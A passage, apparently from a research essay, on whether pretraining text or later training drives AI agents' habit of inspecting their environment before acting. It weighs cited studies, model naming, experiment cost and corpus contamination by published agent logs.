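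The limited evidence so far does not especially favour the mixed view. Inspection increased during Du and colleagues' training, and ordinary training did not make Singh and colleagues' model more brittle. But neither result isolates the checks that are useless in a clean container, which are the ones we would expect training to remove.

The paired machines test the "unused evidence" row. An agent can't tell the clean machine from the cluttered one before it looks, so it should treat them alike. Once a listing shows last year's files, it should choose a different folder or ask the user. If it still runs the same `cp` command on both machines, better priors and more frequent checks would not have saved the files. All the rows could be partly true, and a developer would care more about the size of each effect than about which one came first.

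### Why existing training results cannot settle it

Published comparisons tend to start too late in training to isolate the effect of text. Singh and colleagues call Qwen3-8B their "base model", but Qwen3 models that have had only pretraining carry the suffix "-Base", like the Qwen3-4B-Base in *EnvSimBench*. The name suggests that Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training, perhaps including reinforcement learning. If so, its low success on altered tasks before the experiment can't be attributed to text. Du and colleagues also started from a model without the suffix, so the doubling in the number of files it read shows the effect of more training rather than the effect of the first such training.

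*EnvSimBench* fine-tuned a pretrained model, but as a simulator that never had to decide whether to look before deleting something. The studies of bananas and nannies tested models on single sentences, after pretraining only. These results and those for agents come from different models on different tasks, and any of those differences could explain a gap between them.

The full experiment would be expensive. Du and colleagues' training run used about 15,000 hours of container time, and the proposed design needs three runs. Using a small model and short tasks would cost far less, but the results might not predict how a leading agent behaves. Outside researchers would also need a model whose developers have released a version from each stage.

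Even a model that has only been pretrained may no longer show the effect of ordinary writing alone. If its corpus includes published records of agent runs, its training data contains thousands of sessions that began in clean containers, and their effect would look like an effect of ordinary writing. Researchers could retrain a small model from scratch without those records, or use a model whose corpus predates them.
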